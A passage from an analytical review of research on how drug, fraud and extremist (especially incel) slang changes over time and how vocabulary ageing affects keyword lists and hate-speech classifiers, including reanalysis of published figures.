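Cantreader reports a word as jargon only if its use on the crime forum differs from its use on Reddit and its use on Reddit resembles its use on Wikipedia. The comparison with Wikipedia removes words that are unusual only on Reddit, such as "damage", which Reddit users often use when discussing computer games. A second component then estimates what kind of thing the jargon refers to. It gave a 93% probability that "popcorn" meant marijuana.

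Cantreader reported 3,462 jargon terms. It found 598 of the 774 terms the researchers had already confirmed, a recall of 77.2%. The researchers checked a random sample of 200 of the other terms it reported and judged 182 to be real jargon, a precision of 91%. Cantreader only handled single words, so it could not find a code such as "dog food" for heroin.

Yuan and colleagues describe 2,491 of the terms as never known before. If the 91% precision holds for these, about 220 are mistakes. The rest were new to the people who compile lists, but criminals may already have known them. Of the 736 drug terms, 692 were missing from the DEA's list. One was "mango" for marijuana, which appeared in 540 threads about drug trading, so many forum members must have understood it long before Cantreader reported it.

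The study also shows how poorly an official list can match the language of a particular market. Yuan and colleagues started with the DEA's 1,734 code words and 1,292 names of criminal products from earlier research. They could confirm only 774 of these terms as jargon in the forum threads. The DEA lists "car" for cocaine, for example, but the researchers found no thread that used it that way. Dealers may still say "car" on the street or in private messages, so its absence from the forums does not show that it is no longer used.

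Some of the paper's totals are inconsistent. Its abstract says that Cantreader processed over a million threads from four underground forums, but the four archives contain 375,993. The larger total appears to include Reddit posts. The paper also says that a quarter of underground threads, or 376,989, contained jargon. That is more than all the threads in the four archives, so the quarter can't be the share of crime-forum threads that used jargon.

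### New forum terms each month

Yuan and colleagues provide much less evidence on how jargon changes than on how to find it. They report that about 25 new jargon terms appeared each month on Hack Forums, with surges in 2010 and 2013. Over the 83 months the archive covers, that would amount to roughly 2,075 terms.

A term counts as "new" here when it first appears in the archive, so even old terms count as new when the archive begins. The number of threads also grew quickly on all four forums, and more text will contain more rare words even if nobody has invented any. Both effects inflate 25 a month as an estimate of how many terms people created. But Cantreader ignored words that appeared in fewer than 20 different contexts, which lowers the estimate because some terms coined near the end of the archive had no time to qualify. The study doesn't give enough information to tell whether this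 outweighed the other two effects.

The paper's introduction gives another figure, about 28 new drug terms each month, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the results. Silk Road's archive covers 30 months, which at that rate would yield 840 drug terms, but Cantreader found only 736 across all the forums. The paper also gives an "increase rate" of 5.2% without saying whether this refers to the whole vocabulary or to the number of new terms each month. Neither number is a sound basis for an operator to plan updates.

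Yuan and colleagues' only evidence about lifespans is that some terms lasted for years, and they did not count how many fell out of use. "Ccs", for credit cards, appeared from March 2008 to May 2016 and was still in use when the archives ended. Fraud terms can therefore last at least eight years, but this one example doesn't show how many do.

The closest the study comes to following terms over time is a chart of four words on Hack Forums from 2008 to 2015. "Rat" (9,445 threads) stands for remote access trojan, a program that lets an attacker control someone else's computer. "Ivy" (350 threads), "xtreme" (261) and "loki" (46) are names of specific programs of this type. Discussion of these tools surged between February 2009 and October 2011 as several of them became popular. A small peak in February 2015 coincided with the release of a new version of DarkComet, another such tool.

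Product names like these become more or less common as people start or stop using the products, much as new drugs bring new names. The general word "rat" remained useful because it applied to each new program. A fraud lexicon would therefore need new entries whenever criminals adopted new tools, even if nobody renamed an old tool to avoid detection. The general terms might need updating much less often, though four words are too few to establish this.

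Yuan and colleagues also looked for the jargon on Reddit, where they found 675 threads related to criminal activity. In 48.3% of these, the writers used the jargon without the ordinary word for what it described, so a safeguard that checked only for the ordinary words would have missed them. Reddit prohibited such posts, but 73 had been online for more than a year. If moderators leave coded advertisements up that long, sellers have little reason to change the code.

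A more recent study covers a longer period but still gives no rate at which jargon appears or disappears, because it compares languages and topics rather than years. In *Investigating and Comparing Discussion Topics in Multilingual Underground Forums*, Mischinger, Pastrana and colleagues (2026) studied about 1.1 million posts from an invitation-only crime forum, going back 18 years. They grouped paragraphs by topic and looked for words that seemed out of place, which can reveal a hidden meaning. About 80% of the paragraphs were originally in Russian, which an English lexicon would not cover.

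### Why sellers keep familiar terms

A term that police and moderators know may still be worth keeping if it helps a seller gain trust. In *Argot as a Trust Signal*, Hughes, Caines and Hutchings examined this using posts from over 630,000 Hack Forums members. They use "argot" to mean both slang and technical jargon. An example is "ewhoring", a fraud in which criminals use someone else's sexual images to convince victims that they are paying for an online sexual encounter.

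Members of a crime forum risk being cheated by a seller or dealing with an undercover police officer. They can give each other reputation votes, but a newcomer starts with none. Hughes and colleagues suggest that newcomers use the forum's slang to show that they know the community. This is easier for someone who already belongs than for an outsider, who has to learn the words first.

To measure argot, three specialists labelled 500 words from the forum, and the researchers used these labels to train a classifier to label the rest. The classifier labelled 72% of the test words correctly. The specialists agreed only moderately with one another, so the counts of argot are approximate.

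The researchers then tracked how much argot members used per post during their first two years. Of the 2,092 members who posted every month, 660 used much less argot over time while their reputation rose. Of the 24,541 who were active for 12 to 23 months, 2,780 showed a similar pattern, with most of the drop in argot coming in the first five months. Hughes and colleagues conclude that these members relied on argot until their reputation scores made it unnecessary. But most members did not follow this pattern. In the largest group of those who posted every month, argot use hardly changed.

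The evidence for a relationship between argot use and reputation across the whole forum is unclear. Hughes and colleagues report a strong negative correlation, meaning that members who used more argot tended to have lower reputation scores, but the coefficient they print is positive (0.740), which would mean the opposite. A second analysis, which used completed trades instead of reputation votes, has the same contradiction. Their argument therefore depends on the groups they followed over time, and they leave open whether a change in argot comes before or after a change in reputation.

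If argot does help newcomers gain trust, sellers have a reason to keep established terms. A newly invented word can't show that its user belongs, because other members don't know it yet. A seller may therefore prefer a familiar term even after it has appeared in a police glossary. But publication also makes the term easier for an undercover officer or a cheat to copy, so it becomes weaker evidence that its user belongs, which could push members towards newer words. The study measured how much argot people used and didn't follow individual words, so it can't show which effect is stronger.

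### Whether slang has a half-life

None of these studies supports a half-life estimate for drug or fraud slang, because none measured how a fixed set of terms' share of mentions changed over time. Among these sources, only the DEA's two editions record terms disappearing, and they show only that the terms disappeared from the list.

A half-life calculated from the DEA's editions is meaningless because it depends on a few editing decisions. Nine of the 12 names for marijuana concentrates remained after 14 months, which implies a half-life of about 34 months if the rate of loss is constant. All 31 fentanyl names remained, so their half-life would be infinite. Even an accurate count of lost names would only give the half-life of the entries. It would not measure coverage, which depends on how often people use each name.

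The monthly figure for Hack Forums also can't show how much coverage a lexicon would lose, because Yuan and colleagues don't compare month by month how often people used the new terms and the old.

To estimate a half-life, researchers would have to choose a date, list the terms in use in one market, and count the mentions of listed and unlisted terms in each later month. They would need to keep searching for unlisted terms to know how many mentions the list missed. Dated forum archives and daily searches like those in Thailand could provide the text.

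Code words make the counting harder because the words seldom disappear. People will keep writing "popcorn" and "car" after dealers stop using them for drugs. A simple frequency count would show no change, so researchers would have to check samples from each period to find out what the words meant.

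## How fast extremist vocabulary changes

Extremist forums provide better evidence than drug markets on how long words last, because researchers have followed individual terms through archives of dated posts. The best-measured vocabulary is that of incels ("involuntary celibates"), an online movement of men who blame women for their lack of sexual relationships. Incels are part of the manosphere, a wider group of anti-women communities, and some have carried out mass killings, such as the 2018 Toronto van attack.

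### Incel words across Reddit's bans

For *The incel lexicon* (2021), Gothard and colleagues collected about 3.6 million comments posted from 2016 to early 2020 in three incel forums on Reddit. They report that Reddit banned r/Incels in November 2017 and its successor, r/Braincels, in September 2019. The third forum, r/Shortcels, was one of several replacements.

The researchers ranked words by frequency in these comments and in 2.1 million random Reddit comments, then looked for large differences in rank. "Women" ranked 27th on the incel forums and 516th in the random sample. "Blackpill", the belief that unattractive men can do nothing to improve their prospects, ranked 403rd on the forums and about 45,900th in the random sample. The comparison produced a list of 22 terms.

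Gothard and colleagues combined some related forms, such as "chad" and "chads" (attractive, successful men), which left 16 terms to track. For each term, they tested whether the share of comments containing it kept returning to a stable level.

| Evidence that use was steady | Ordinary English words | Slang |
|---|---|---|
| Strong (5% significance level) | women, men, ugly, cope, sex, attractive, personality, virgin | roastie, manlet |
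| Weaker (10% level) | none | incel, normie, chad, femoid |
| None | none | foid, blackpill |

The ordinary words were steadier than the slang. Eight of the ten terms with strong evidence of steady use are words that any English speaker knows, and a safeguard can't treat "women" or "personality" as a sign of extremism. Only two of the eight slang terms had such evidence: "roastie" (an insult for women) and "manlet" (a short man).

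"Foid", a short form of "femoid", is a derogatory word for a woman. Its use began to rise in May 2018 and later levelled off. When Gothard and colleagues compared word ranks in each month with those in the same month a year earlier, "foids" had risen the most in every month from July to November 2018. A lexicon from early 2018 that lacked the word would have missed a growing number of insults, but adding one entry would have fixed the problem for a long time.

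The bans had no lasting effect on most of this vocabulary. The number of comments fell after each ban, but many of the words returned to their earlier share of comments. A list of these words compiled from r/Incels would therefore have remained useful on the forums that replaced it.

However, the researchers chose the 22 terms from the whole collection at once, which favours words that were common for much of the period. A word that members invented and dropped within three months was unlikely to make the list. The study therefore shows that a core of common words lasted, but it can't show how many rarer ones came and went.

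### Violent language on the forums that followed

Baele, Brace and Ging (2023) studied a wider range of incel sites in *A Diachronic Cross-Platforms Analysis of Violent Extremist Language*. Brace summarises the research in *The incelosphere and incel violence* and puts the collection at 11.7 million posts from 33 online spaces between 2013 and 2022. The researchers counted words from a dictionary of violent verbs, weapons and dehumanising names for other groups.

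The proportion of these words rose over six years in the main incel spaces. It increased on the early Reddit forums before they closed and was highest on Incels.is, an independent forum that has been the centre of the movement since Reddit banned r/Braincels. The bans did not stop the increase, although the study can't show what would have happened without them.

These results measure how violent the language was, not how quickly words were replaced. They suggest that the dictionary's words as a group did not fall out of use among incels, since their total share would then have fallen. But Baele and colleagues took the words from the posts themselves, so the dictionary may include some that became common only late in the period. Those words could have raised the total even while older ones were disappearing.

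### What a general word list misses

A safeguard that starts with a general list of terms will miss much of a community's vocabulary even before that vocabulary changes. Yoder, Perry and colleagues (2023) measured this gap in *Identity Construction in a Misogynist Incels Forum*, using 6.2 million comments posted on Incels.is between November 2017 and April 2021. They started with a general list of 19,050 terms for groups of people, such as "women", and found 7,244 of them in the comments.

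They used embeddings to find the community's own terms, much as Simpson and colleagues did for marijuana. They considered only words that occurred at least 1,000 times and added 84 of them to the general list, which raised the number of mentions detected from 6.46 million to 8.91 million. The general list alone had missed about 27% of the mentions that the expanded list detected.

The larger list omits community terms that occurred fewer than 1,000 times, so the general list may have missed more than 27% of mentions. But the added terms include "holes" and "traps", which also have everyday meanings, so some of the extra mentions may not refer to people. Many mentions of women or men are also harmless, so the 27% doesn't measure how much harmful content the general list missed. Almost a quarter of the mentions of women used derogatory words particular to the community.

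Yoder and colleagues also found changes in how often incels mentioned different groups. Mentions of women and men stayed steady or fell slightly, while mentions of LGBTQ+ people rose. Mentions of Black people increased in 2020, peaked in June during the protests against police brutality, and remained higher than before. A lexicon of only insults for women would probably have covered a shrinking share of the forum's hateful language, even if those insults had stayed the same.

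Many of the community's terms were already familiar from Reddit. "Foid", "femoid", "chad", "manlet" and "roastie" are all on Gothard and colleagues' list, and their plurals are among the 25 most frequent new terms that Yoder and colleagues found. The two collections overlap in time but come from different platforms, so the community evidently kept using these words after it moved.

### Word parts as a longer-lasting target

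Incels form many new words by adding a familiar ending. *A Lexicon for Studying Radicalization in Incel Communities* (Klein and Golbeck, 2024) explains the most common endings. A word ending in "-cel" names a type of incel, often by what he blames for his lack of success. A "wristcel", for example, blames his thin wrists. The ending "-maxx" means improving something to attract women, as in "looksmaxxing", and "-mog" means outdoing another man, as in "heightmog".

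Anyone who knows these endings can invent a word that other members will understand immediately. In one exchange that Klein and Golbeck reproduce, three users came up with ten ethnic labels ending in "-cel", most of them based on foods. Someone maintaining a list would have to add all ten without knowing which would catch on, whereas a rule that matched the ending would flag each one on first use.

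Yoder and colleagues found more than 1,500 different words containing "cel" on Incels.is, many of which they say were names for types of incel. A rule that flagged every word containing "cel" would also catch "cancel" and "parcel", so it would need to exclude ordinary dictionary words, as well as names such as Marcel. It would also have to allow for grammatical endings, as in "gymcelling".

Klein and Golbeck's lexicon contains 64 words and word parts from 9.2 million posts written between 2016 and 2023. They combined all the years, so the lexicon doesn't show which parts stayed in use throughout. Two unusual words are better evidence that "-cel" lasted. In Gothard and colleagues' data, "blackops2cel" rose more in rank between June and July 2017 than any other word. Klein and Golbeck found "higlandparkcel", a misspelled reference to the July 2022 mass shooting in Highland Park, Illinois. People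 were therefore still making new words with "-cel" at least five years after "blackops2cel" rose, whether or not either word lasted.

A few word parts can cover a large share of a vocabulary. In *IYKYK* (De Kock, Talat and colleagues, 2025), a specialist examined 3,050 candidate words from Incels.is and identified 1,401 as in-group terms. Of these, 570 (41%) contained at least one of seven parts: "pill", "mog", "maxx", "cel", "chad", "cuck" or "oid". The other 831 would still need separate entries or some other method. The researchers counted distinct words, so it is unclear what share of mentions the seven parts would cover.

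These patterns also help language models. Llama 3.3, the best of the seven models at deciding whether a word was incel language, had an F1 of 80.0%. This fell to 71.0% when de Kock and colleagues left out the terms containing the seven parts. But Llama could recognise a pattern and still misinterpret it. It sometimes took "-cel" to mean excelling at something, and it explained "mentalcels" as intellectually inclined, socially isolated people, when the word refers to incels who blame mental illness.

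A rule for word parts also can't show whether a post is harmful. A man who calls himself a "gymcel" may only be discussing exercise. Klein and Golbeck warn that using these words doesn't prove someone is radicalised, and that some of the words may spread beyond incel communities. The rule is therefore more useful for choosing posts to examine than for blocking them automatically. It would still need updating when members adopt a new ending, but much less often than a list of every word they form.

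### Whether in-group terms change their use

A word can stay common while its use changes. To measure this, *Inducing lexicons of in-group language with socio-temporal context* (de Kock, 2024) analysed over four million posts and comments from 50 manosphere forums on Reddit between April and December 2018.

For each month, de Kock calculated how much more often each user wrote each word than expected from Reddit in general. A program condensed these figures into embeddings for the words and users. Two words have similar embeddings if the same users favour them, whereas the embeddings in Simpson and colleagues' drug study depended on neighbouring words. The program also penalised large differences between a word's embeddings in successive months, so that they would change only when there was enough evidence in the data.

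De Kock then added up the changes over the nine months:

*V* = Σ (1 − cos(*w*ₜ, *w*ₜ₊₁)), for *t* = 1 to 8

Here *w*ₜ is the word's embedding in month *t*, and cos is the cosine similarity. A word with a similarity of 0.98 at each of the eight steps would score 0.16, and one with a similarity of 0.90 at each step would score 0.80.

Rare words generally changed more than common ones, partly because the program had less data on them. When de Kock allowed for word frequency, the manosphere's own terms tended to change less than other words. De Kock suggests that members have a reason to use these terms "correctly", which is to show that they belong. De Kock based the comparison on lines fitted to a chart and does not report a significance test for the difference.

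Nine months is also too short to show whether a term lasts for years. De Kock included only words that more than 20 people used, and only users who were active in at least three of the months. This excluded most words that one person invented and a few others repeated. The penalty on change applied to every word, so it doesn't by itself explain why in-group terms were steadier. It may, however, have made sudden shifts in use look smaller.

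### Rapid invention around a stable core

Incels can constantly invent words and still write mostly with familiar ones. De Kock mainly measured common terms, as did Gothard and colleagues, and both studies found considerable stability. The new words that Klein and Golbeck describe are mostly variations on existing ones, and many are probably rare.

Gothard and colleagues found that a few "-cel" words were very common and many were rare, roughly following Zipf's law. In its simplest form, this law makes a word's frequency inversely proportional to its rank, so the tenth most common word appears a tenth as often as the first. If 1,500 words followed this pattern exactly, the top 100 would account for about 66% of mentions:

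(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1500) ≈ 5.19 / 7.89 ≈ 0.66

If incels kept their 100 most common words and replaced the other 1,400 every year, turnover would be 93%, but a list of those 100 words would still cover 66% of mentions. A rule that matches "-cel" could also catch the remaining 34%, including words coined after the rule was written. The real proportions may differ.

Occasionally a new word enters the core vocabulary, as "foid" did in 2018, and omitting it can reduce a lexicon's coverage more than omitting hundreds of rare variants.

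### White supremacist and jihadist vocabulary

Incel forums may be a poor guide to other movements. De Kock and colleagues also examined 3,050 candidate words from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, and confirmed only 399 as in-group terms, compared with 1,401 from Incels.is. A different specialist judged each forum's words, which may explain some of the gap. The counts combine posts from 2018 to 2024, so they measure the size of each vocabulary, not how fast it changed.

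Stormfront's terms more often rely on acronyms and symbols. "KLASP", for example, stands for "Klannish Loyalty a Sacred Principle", a Ku Klux Klan phrase, but Llama wrongly expanded it as "Keep Loyalty And Safety Paramount". A safeguard would not be able to work out the correct meaning from a rule for word endings or from the rest of the sentence, so it would need to have the phrase in its training data or look it up.

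In *Triggered*, De Kock and Hovy (2026) tracked the weekly frequency of distinctive words on Stormfront, Incels.is and r/News, a general news forum on Reddit. For each word, they tested whether its use on one forum helped predict its use on another up to six weeks later. This can show which forum's usage tended to change first, but not that one forum influenced the other.

They found 17 such relationships, 11 of which ran from r/News to Stormfront. Most of the words concerned current events, such as "protests" and "cdc" (the US public health agency). Both forums may have been reacting to the same news, with Stormfront slightly slower. Nine of the 17 statistical models also left patterns in the data unexplained, which weakens the evidence for those words. The researchers excluded words that were too rare in either forum, which removed much of the specialised vocabulary, so the results reflect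 changing topics more than the turnover of code words.

Research on Swedish forums found movement in the opposite direction. According to de Kock and Hovy, Boholm and colleagues (2025) compared a more radical and a less radical community's use of dogwhistles, which are expressions with a hidden hateful meaning. Usage changed first in the more radical community, then changed similarly in the other. Boholm and colleagues measured shifts in meaning by quarter, while de Kock and Hovy measured weekly frequency, so the two results don't contradict each other. If the Swedish pattern is common, maintainers could learn some new meanings from radical forums before they reach larger platforms.

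None of these studies measures how fast jihadist vocabulary changes, but De Kock notes that Rowe and Saif's 2016 study of online support for ISIS included a seven-year-old lexicon. That lexicon would have dated from about 2009, four years before the group began calling itself ISIS.

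## What ageing vocabulary does to a safeguard's accuracy

New vocabulary may reduce the accuracy of a classifier or language model less than that of a keyword list, because the models also use the rest of the sentence. Researchers usually measure the loss by scoring a model on texts from different periods and comparing the results.

A lower score on newer text can have at least three causes. The text may contain new words that the model doesn't recognise. It may cover new topics, with familiar kinds of abuse aimed at people and events absent from the model's training data. Or the mix of cases may have changed. F1 usually falls when harmful posts become rarer, even if the model handles each kind of post as well as before. Adding vocabulary to a safeguard can help with new words and some new topics, but not with a changed mix.

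### GPT-4o's falling score

Di Bonaventura and colleagues asked 20 language models to classify Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022 as "respectful" or "toxic". GPT-4o had the best average score, but its F1 on hateful posts fell every year, from 0.762 in 2017 to 0.603 in 2022. Its F1 on the other posts hardly changed (0.737 and 0.742). For most models, F1 fell on hateful posts and rose on the rest. The researchers attribute this to the models' reliance on older senses of words.

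A change in the share of hateful posts from year to year could produce the same pattern. The paper doesn't give each year's share, but its scores for another model, FLAN-T5-small, allow an estimate. The estimates and recalculated scores that follow are not from the paper.

FLAN-T5-small had an F1 of 0 on hateful posts in every year, so it appears to have labelled everything non-hateful. Its recall on non-hateful posts would then be 1, and its precision would equal their share of all posts, *q*. This gives

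F1 = 2*q* / (1 + *q*), and therefore *q* = F1 / (2 − F1)

A classifier that labels every post non-hateful had an F1 on non-hateful posts of 0.671 in 2017 and 0.828 in 2022, which means the share of hateful posts fell from about 50% to 29%.

GPT-4o's error rates follow from its own two scores for each year. Let *TP* be the share of all posts that it correctly called hateful, *TN* the share that it correctly called non-hateful, and *E* the share that it got wrong:

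F1 (hateful) = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *E*)

F1 (non-hateful) = 2*TN* / (2*TN* + *E*)

*TP* + *TN* + *E* = 1

For 2017, the solution is *TP* = 0.40, *TN* = 0.35 and *E* = 0.25. GPT-4o therefore caught 0.40 / 0.495, or 81%, of the hateful posts and wrongly flagged 31% of the others. The middle column of figures below applies these two rates to the 2022 mix.

| Per 1,000 posts | 2017 | 2022 at 2017's error rates | 2022 as measured |
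|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 495 | 294 | 294 |
| Caught | 400 | 237 | 238 |
| Missed | 95 | 57 | 56 |
| False alarms | 155 | 216 | 257 |
| F1 on hateful posts | 0.762 | 0.635 | 0.603 |

The changed mix of posts alone would have lowered F1 by 0.127, four fifths of the measured fall of 0.159. The rest came from false alarms, which rose from 31% to 36% of non-hateful posts. GPT-4o caught the same share of hateful posts in both years, which one would not expect if newer wording were causing it to miss hate.

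The same method gives varied results for other models.

| Model | F1 in 2017 | F1 in 2022 | F1 expected from the mix alone | Share of hateful posts caught, 2017 and 2022 | Share of other posts flagged, 2017 and 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mT0-large | 0.505 | 0.381 | 0.384 | 49%, 49% | 44%, 44% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.685 | 0.525 | 0.503 | 87%, 93% | 66%, 67% |
| Perspective API | 0.494 | 0.443 | 0.461 | 35%, 34% | 8%, 8% |
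| FLAN-T5-xl | 0.748 | 0.557 | 0.645 | 74%, 66% | 23%, 30% |

Di Bonaventura and colleagues use mT0-large as their example of long-term decline, but its error rates were almost identical in the two years. GPT-3.5-turbo did slightly better in 2022 than expected from the mix alone. Of these four, only FLAN-T5-xl became noticeably worse at both catching hateful posts and not flagging the others.

Flagging half of all posts at random would show the same decline. Its F1 on hateful posts would be about 0.50 in 2017 and 0.37 in 2022, while its F1 on the other posts would rise from 0.50 to 0.59.

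The mix of posts still matters to an operator. About 72% of the 2017 posts that GPT-4o flagged were hateful, but only 48% of the 2022 posts it flagged were, so human reviewers would have spent more of their time on false alarms. Teaching the model new slang would not have prevented most of that drop.

### What the Reddit posts contain

The estimated shares depend on the assumption that FLAN-T5-small never labelled a post hateful, but the dataset's original description supports them. *Improving the Detection of Multilingual Online Attacks with Rich Social Media Data* (Haber, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) reports that 31.8% of the 3,000 test posts contained attacks. The yearly estimates average 32% if each year's share of the test set matches its share of the whole dataset. The share of attacks also fell in all 15,000 labelled posts, from 51.9% in 2017 to 38.7% in 2022. Most of these posts came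 from keyword searches and other methods that favoured attacks, so the figures don't show how common attacks were on Reddit.

Under the same assumption about years, only about 140 test posts date from 2017, so GPT-4o's F1 for that year is uncertain by roughly 0.08 in either direction. Its increase in false alarms could easily be due to chance, and so could the changes in FLAN-T5-xl's error rates. The estimate of four fifths is therefore approximate, and the remaining fifth is weak evidence of ageing.

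The posts are also a poor sample of English slang. Haber and colleagues collected them from forums related to Singapore and its neighbours and filtered out English posts. About 81% of the posts are in Indonesian and 11% in Malay. Di Bonaventura and colleagues used an "English version", which is probably the machine translation that Haber and colleagues produced for one of their own tests. Translation can replace a slang word with a standard one or garble it, and either would change what the test measures.

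The labels cover more than hate speech, because Haber and colleagues counted as an attack any content that directed anger, aggression or malice at an identifiable target. Of the attacks, 70.6% were aimed at individuals and only 8.7% at social groups defined by characteristics such as race or gender. All three annotators agreed on whether a post was an attack in 49.4% of cases, so even an up-to-date model would disagree with many of the labels.

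### One new word at a time

The study's second experiment used the 341 sentence pairs described earlier, which avoids the problem of a changing mix and keeps the topic the same within each pair. Six of the 20 models changed their verdict in more than 10% of the pairs. FLAN-T5-large changed most often (16.0%), followed by GPT-3.5-turbo (14.9%). Perspective API, Google's service for scoring toxic text, changed its verdict in only 2.9% of the pairs and had the highest F1.

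Some of these changes may not be caused by the words being new. Replacing one familiar word with another can also change a model's verdict, and the experiment did not measure how often that happens. GPT-3.5-turbo's training data ends in September 2021, so it should have changed its verdict more often for words from 2022 than for words from 2020, but it did so in 12.4% of the pairs for both years. The highest rate, 21.8%, was for words from 2021, some of which could have been in its training data.

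The type of new word made little difference on average. Models changed their verdict in 6.5% of pairs when the new word was built from older ones, 6.4% when it named something new, and 5.3% when it was an old word in a new sense. These averages include models that gave every sentence the same verdict and so could never change it.

About 6% of the sentences, or 21 of the 341, were hateful. This estimate applies the same formula as before to the score of OpenAI's Moderation API, a separate classifier that apparently labelled every sentence non-hateful. GPT-4o changed its verdict in 32 pairs, so at least 11 of the changes concerned harmless sentences. The experiment shows that a new word can change a model's verdict, but it is too small to show how often a new word causes a model to miss hate.

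In *Leveraging time-dependent lexical features for offensive language detection*, McGillivray, Alahapperuma and colleagues (2022) identified words that gained or lost an offensive meaning between 2019 and 2020 and gave this information to a classifier trained on tweets labelled in 2019. They conclude that systems that account for such changes can perform well without the latest training data. This suggests that some of an old classifier's errors come from particular words, and that its owner could correct these errors word by word.

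### Whether ordinary benchmarks predict ageing

Developers often test models on fixed sets of examples, called static benchmarks. Di Bonaventura and colleagues compared the 20 models' rankings on four static hate-speech benchmarks with their rankings in the two experiments. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

| Static benchmark | Correlation with the 2017–2022 posts (90% interval) | Correlation with the sentence pairs (90% interval) |
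|---|---|---|
| HateCheck | −0.27 (−0.59 to 0.13) | −0.07 (−0.44 to 0.32) |
| Dynabench | −0.15 (−0.50 to 0.24) | −0.31 (−0.61 to 0.08) |
| HateXplain | −0.25 (−0.58 to 0.14) | −0.19 (−0.53 to 0.21) |
| Implicit Hate | −0.28 (−0.60 to 0.11) | 0.19 (−0.20 to 0.53) |

Seven of the eight correlations are negative, but every interval includes zero, so the data don't show that models with high benchmark scores do worse on changing language. However, they make a strong positive relationship unlikely.

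The static benchmarks don't agree closely with one another either. Their average correlation is 0.36, which falls to 0.26 without one pair, Dynabench and HateXplain, that correlate at 0.86. The experiment on dated posts ranked models by their average score over six years, not by how much their scores declined. A low correlation may simply mean that translated Indonesian insults are a different task from the benchmarks. Models retrained on examples written to fool them did very well on some of the benchmarks but scored no better on the dated posts.

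### A newspaper's comments during the pandemic

A better way to measure ageing is to test an outdated classifier and a more current one on the same text. *No Time Like the Present* (Justen, Müller and Niemann, 2022) did this with 256,173 comments submitted to a large German newspaper between November 2018 and June 2020. Professional moderators had rejected 16,850 of them.

The researchers trained one classifier on comments from before the test period, which ran from November 2019 to June 2020. They trained a control classifier on the same number of comments from the whole 20 months, about a third of them from the test period. Neither training set included the test comments. The table gives the classifiers' F1 scores by month.

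| Test month | Outdated classifier | Control classifier | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 0.655 | 0.693 | 0.038 |
| December 2019 | 0.621 | 0.672 | 0.051 |
| January 2020 | 0.641 | 0.651 | 0.010 |
| February 2020 | 0.593 | 0.636 | 0.043 |
| March 2020 | 0.525 | 0.642 | 0.117 |
| April 2020 | 0.532 | 0.617 | 0.085 |
| May 2020 | 0.537 | 0.624 | 0.087 |
| June 2020 | 0.473 | 0.572 | 0.099 |

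The outdated classifier lost 0.182 over the period, but the control classifier, which had seen comments from these months, also lost 0.121, two thirds as much. The later comments may have been harder to judge, or the mix of accepted and rejected comments may have changed, since the researchers balanced it over the whole dataset and not within each month. Moderators may also have changed what they rejected, which would make old training labels wrong even if the language stayed the same.

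The difference between the two classifiers is better evidence of ageing because both judged the same comments. That difference grew from 0.038 to 0.099, with the largest jump in March 2020. It probably understates the effect of ageing, since two thirds of the control classifier's training comments were old too.

The jump coincided with new pandemic vocabulary. "Corona" appeared 123 times in the comments from January and February and 3,019 times in those from March and April. Other new words included "Maskenpflicht" (a requirement to wear masks) and "Hamsterkauf" (panic buying). Both classifiers represented a comment by the 3,000 most frequent words and word pairs, so a word missing from the training comments had no effect on the classification. Modern language models are less limited in this way.

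Most of the new words named subjects of discussion. The lists contain a few insults, such as "Nazisau" (Nazi swine), but nothing that looks like a code invented to avoid moderation. The pandemic brought new words and a new topic at the same time, so the study can't separate their effects.

Justen and colleagues also divided the comments into five consecutive four-month blocks and used 5,007 from each. A classifier trained on one block lost up to 0.31 in F1 on later blocks but little or nothing on earlier ones. They suggest that news coverage builds on older stories, so later comments still contain much of the earlier vocabulary. If so, recent training text would usually cover old language better than old text covers recent language.

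Language models can age quickly too. Justen and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Florio and colleagues of hate speech on Italian Twitter, in which the F1 score of a version of BERT, an early language model, fell by 0.227 over six months, while a simpler classifier's fell by 0.284.

### Five datasets and one cooking show

Jin, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, compared two ways of dividing each of five datasets into training and test posts. One division was random, and the other used the most recent posts for testing. They kept the proportion of abusive posts the same in every part, so that a change in this proportion would not affect the results. The table gives F1 averaged over abusive and non-abusive posts. The models were RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, for English and versions of BERT for the other languages.

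| Dataset | Period covered | Random split | Time split | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, sexism and racism | 33 months | 0.833 | 0.663 | −0.169 |
| Italian, hate against immigrants, Roma and Muslims | 26 months | 0.749 | 0.651 | −0.097 |
| Spanish, hate speech | 10 months | 0.734 | 0.727 | −0.008 |
| Chinese, sexism | 8 years | 0.775 | 0.768 | −0.007 |
| English, abuse and hate | 10 days | 0.885 | 0.880 | −0.005 |

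Elapsed time alone doesn't explain these results, since the Chinese dataset covers the longest period and shows almost no decline. That dataset came from searches for general terms such as "feminism" and "gender discrimination", while the searches for the English sexism and racism dataset also included a specific Australian cooking show, *My Kitchen Rules*.

That show accounts for much of the largest decline. Many of the later abusive tweets attacked two contestants, Kat and Andre, who hardly appeared in the training tweets. One tweet, which annotators labelled sexist, said only that Kat was a horrible person and should be eliminated. Models tended to miss such tweets unless they also contained a gender-related word, such as "girls" or "blondes".

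A version of RoBERTa trained on other hate-speech datasets caught 84% of the abusive tweets in the random test but only 40% in the time-split test. Its precision on abusive tweets rose from 83% to 88%, so an operator who monitored only false alarms would have thought the safeguard was improving.

Jin and colleagues then removed names and other topic words from the dataset, which reduced this model's F1 loss from 0.129 to 0.097. That supports their conclusion that changing topics caused most of the decline. But deleting a name doesn't remove the topic from the rest of the tweet, so the remaining loss isn't necessarily due to new slang.

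OpenAssistant, a chatbot that had received no training on this dataset, had an F1 0.072 higher on the later tweets than on the random sample, perhaps because more of the later tweets contained swear words. The later tweets may therefore have been easier in some respects, in which case the comparison understates how much ageing hurt the trained models.

### Hate speech compared with other tasks

Ushio and Camacho-Collados (2024), in *A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models*, tested ten language models on five Twitter tasks. They trained each model twice, once only on tweets from before the test period and once on an equal number of tweets that included some from that period. The table gives the average advantage from including the more recent tweets.

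| Task | Advantage in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Detecting hate speech | 4.5 |
| Finding names of people, places and other entities | 2.4 |
| Deciding what a name refers to | 1.7 |
| Classifying topics | 0.8 |
| Judging whether a tweet is positive or negative | −0.1 |

Outdated examples harmed hate-speech detection the most and had almost no effect on judging sentiment. Ushio and Camacho-Collados suggest that people can express approval or disapproval without mentioning a current event, whereas the hate-speech tweets were often about particular events or people.

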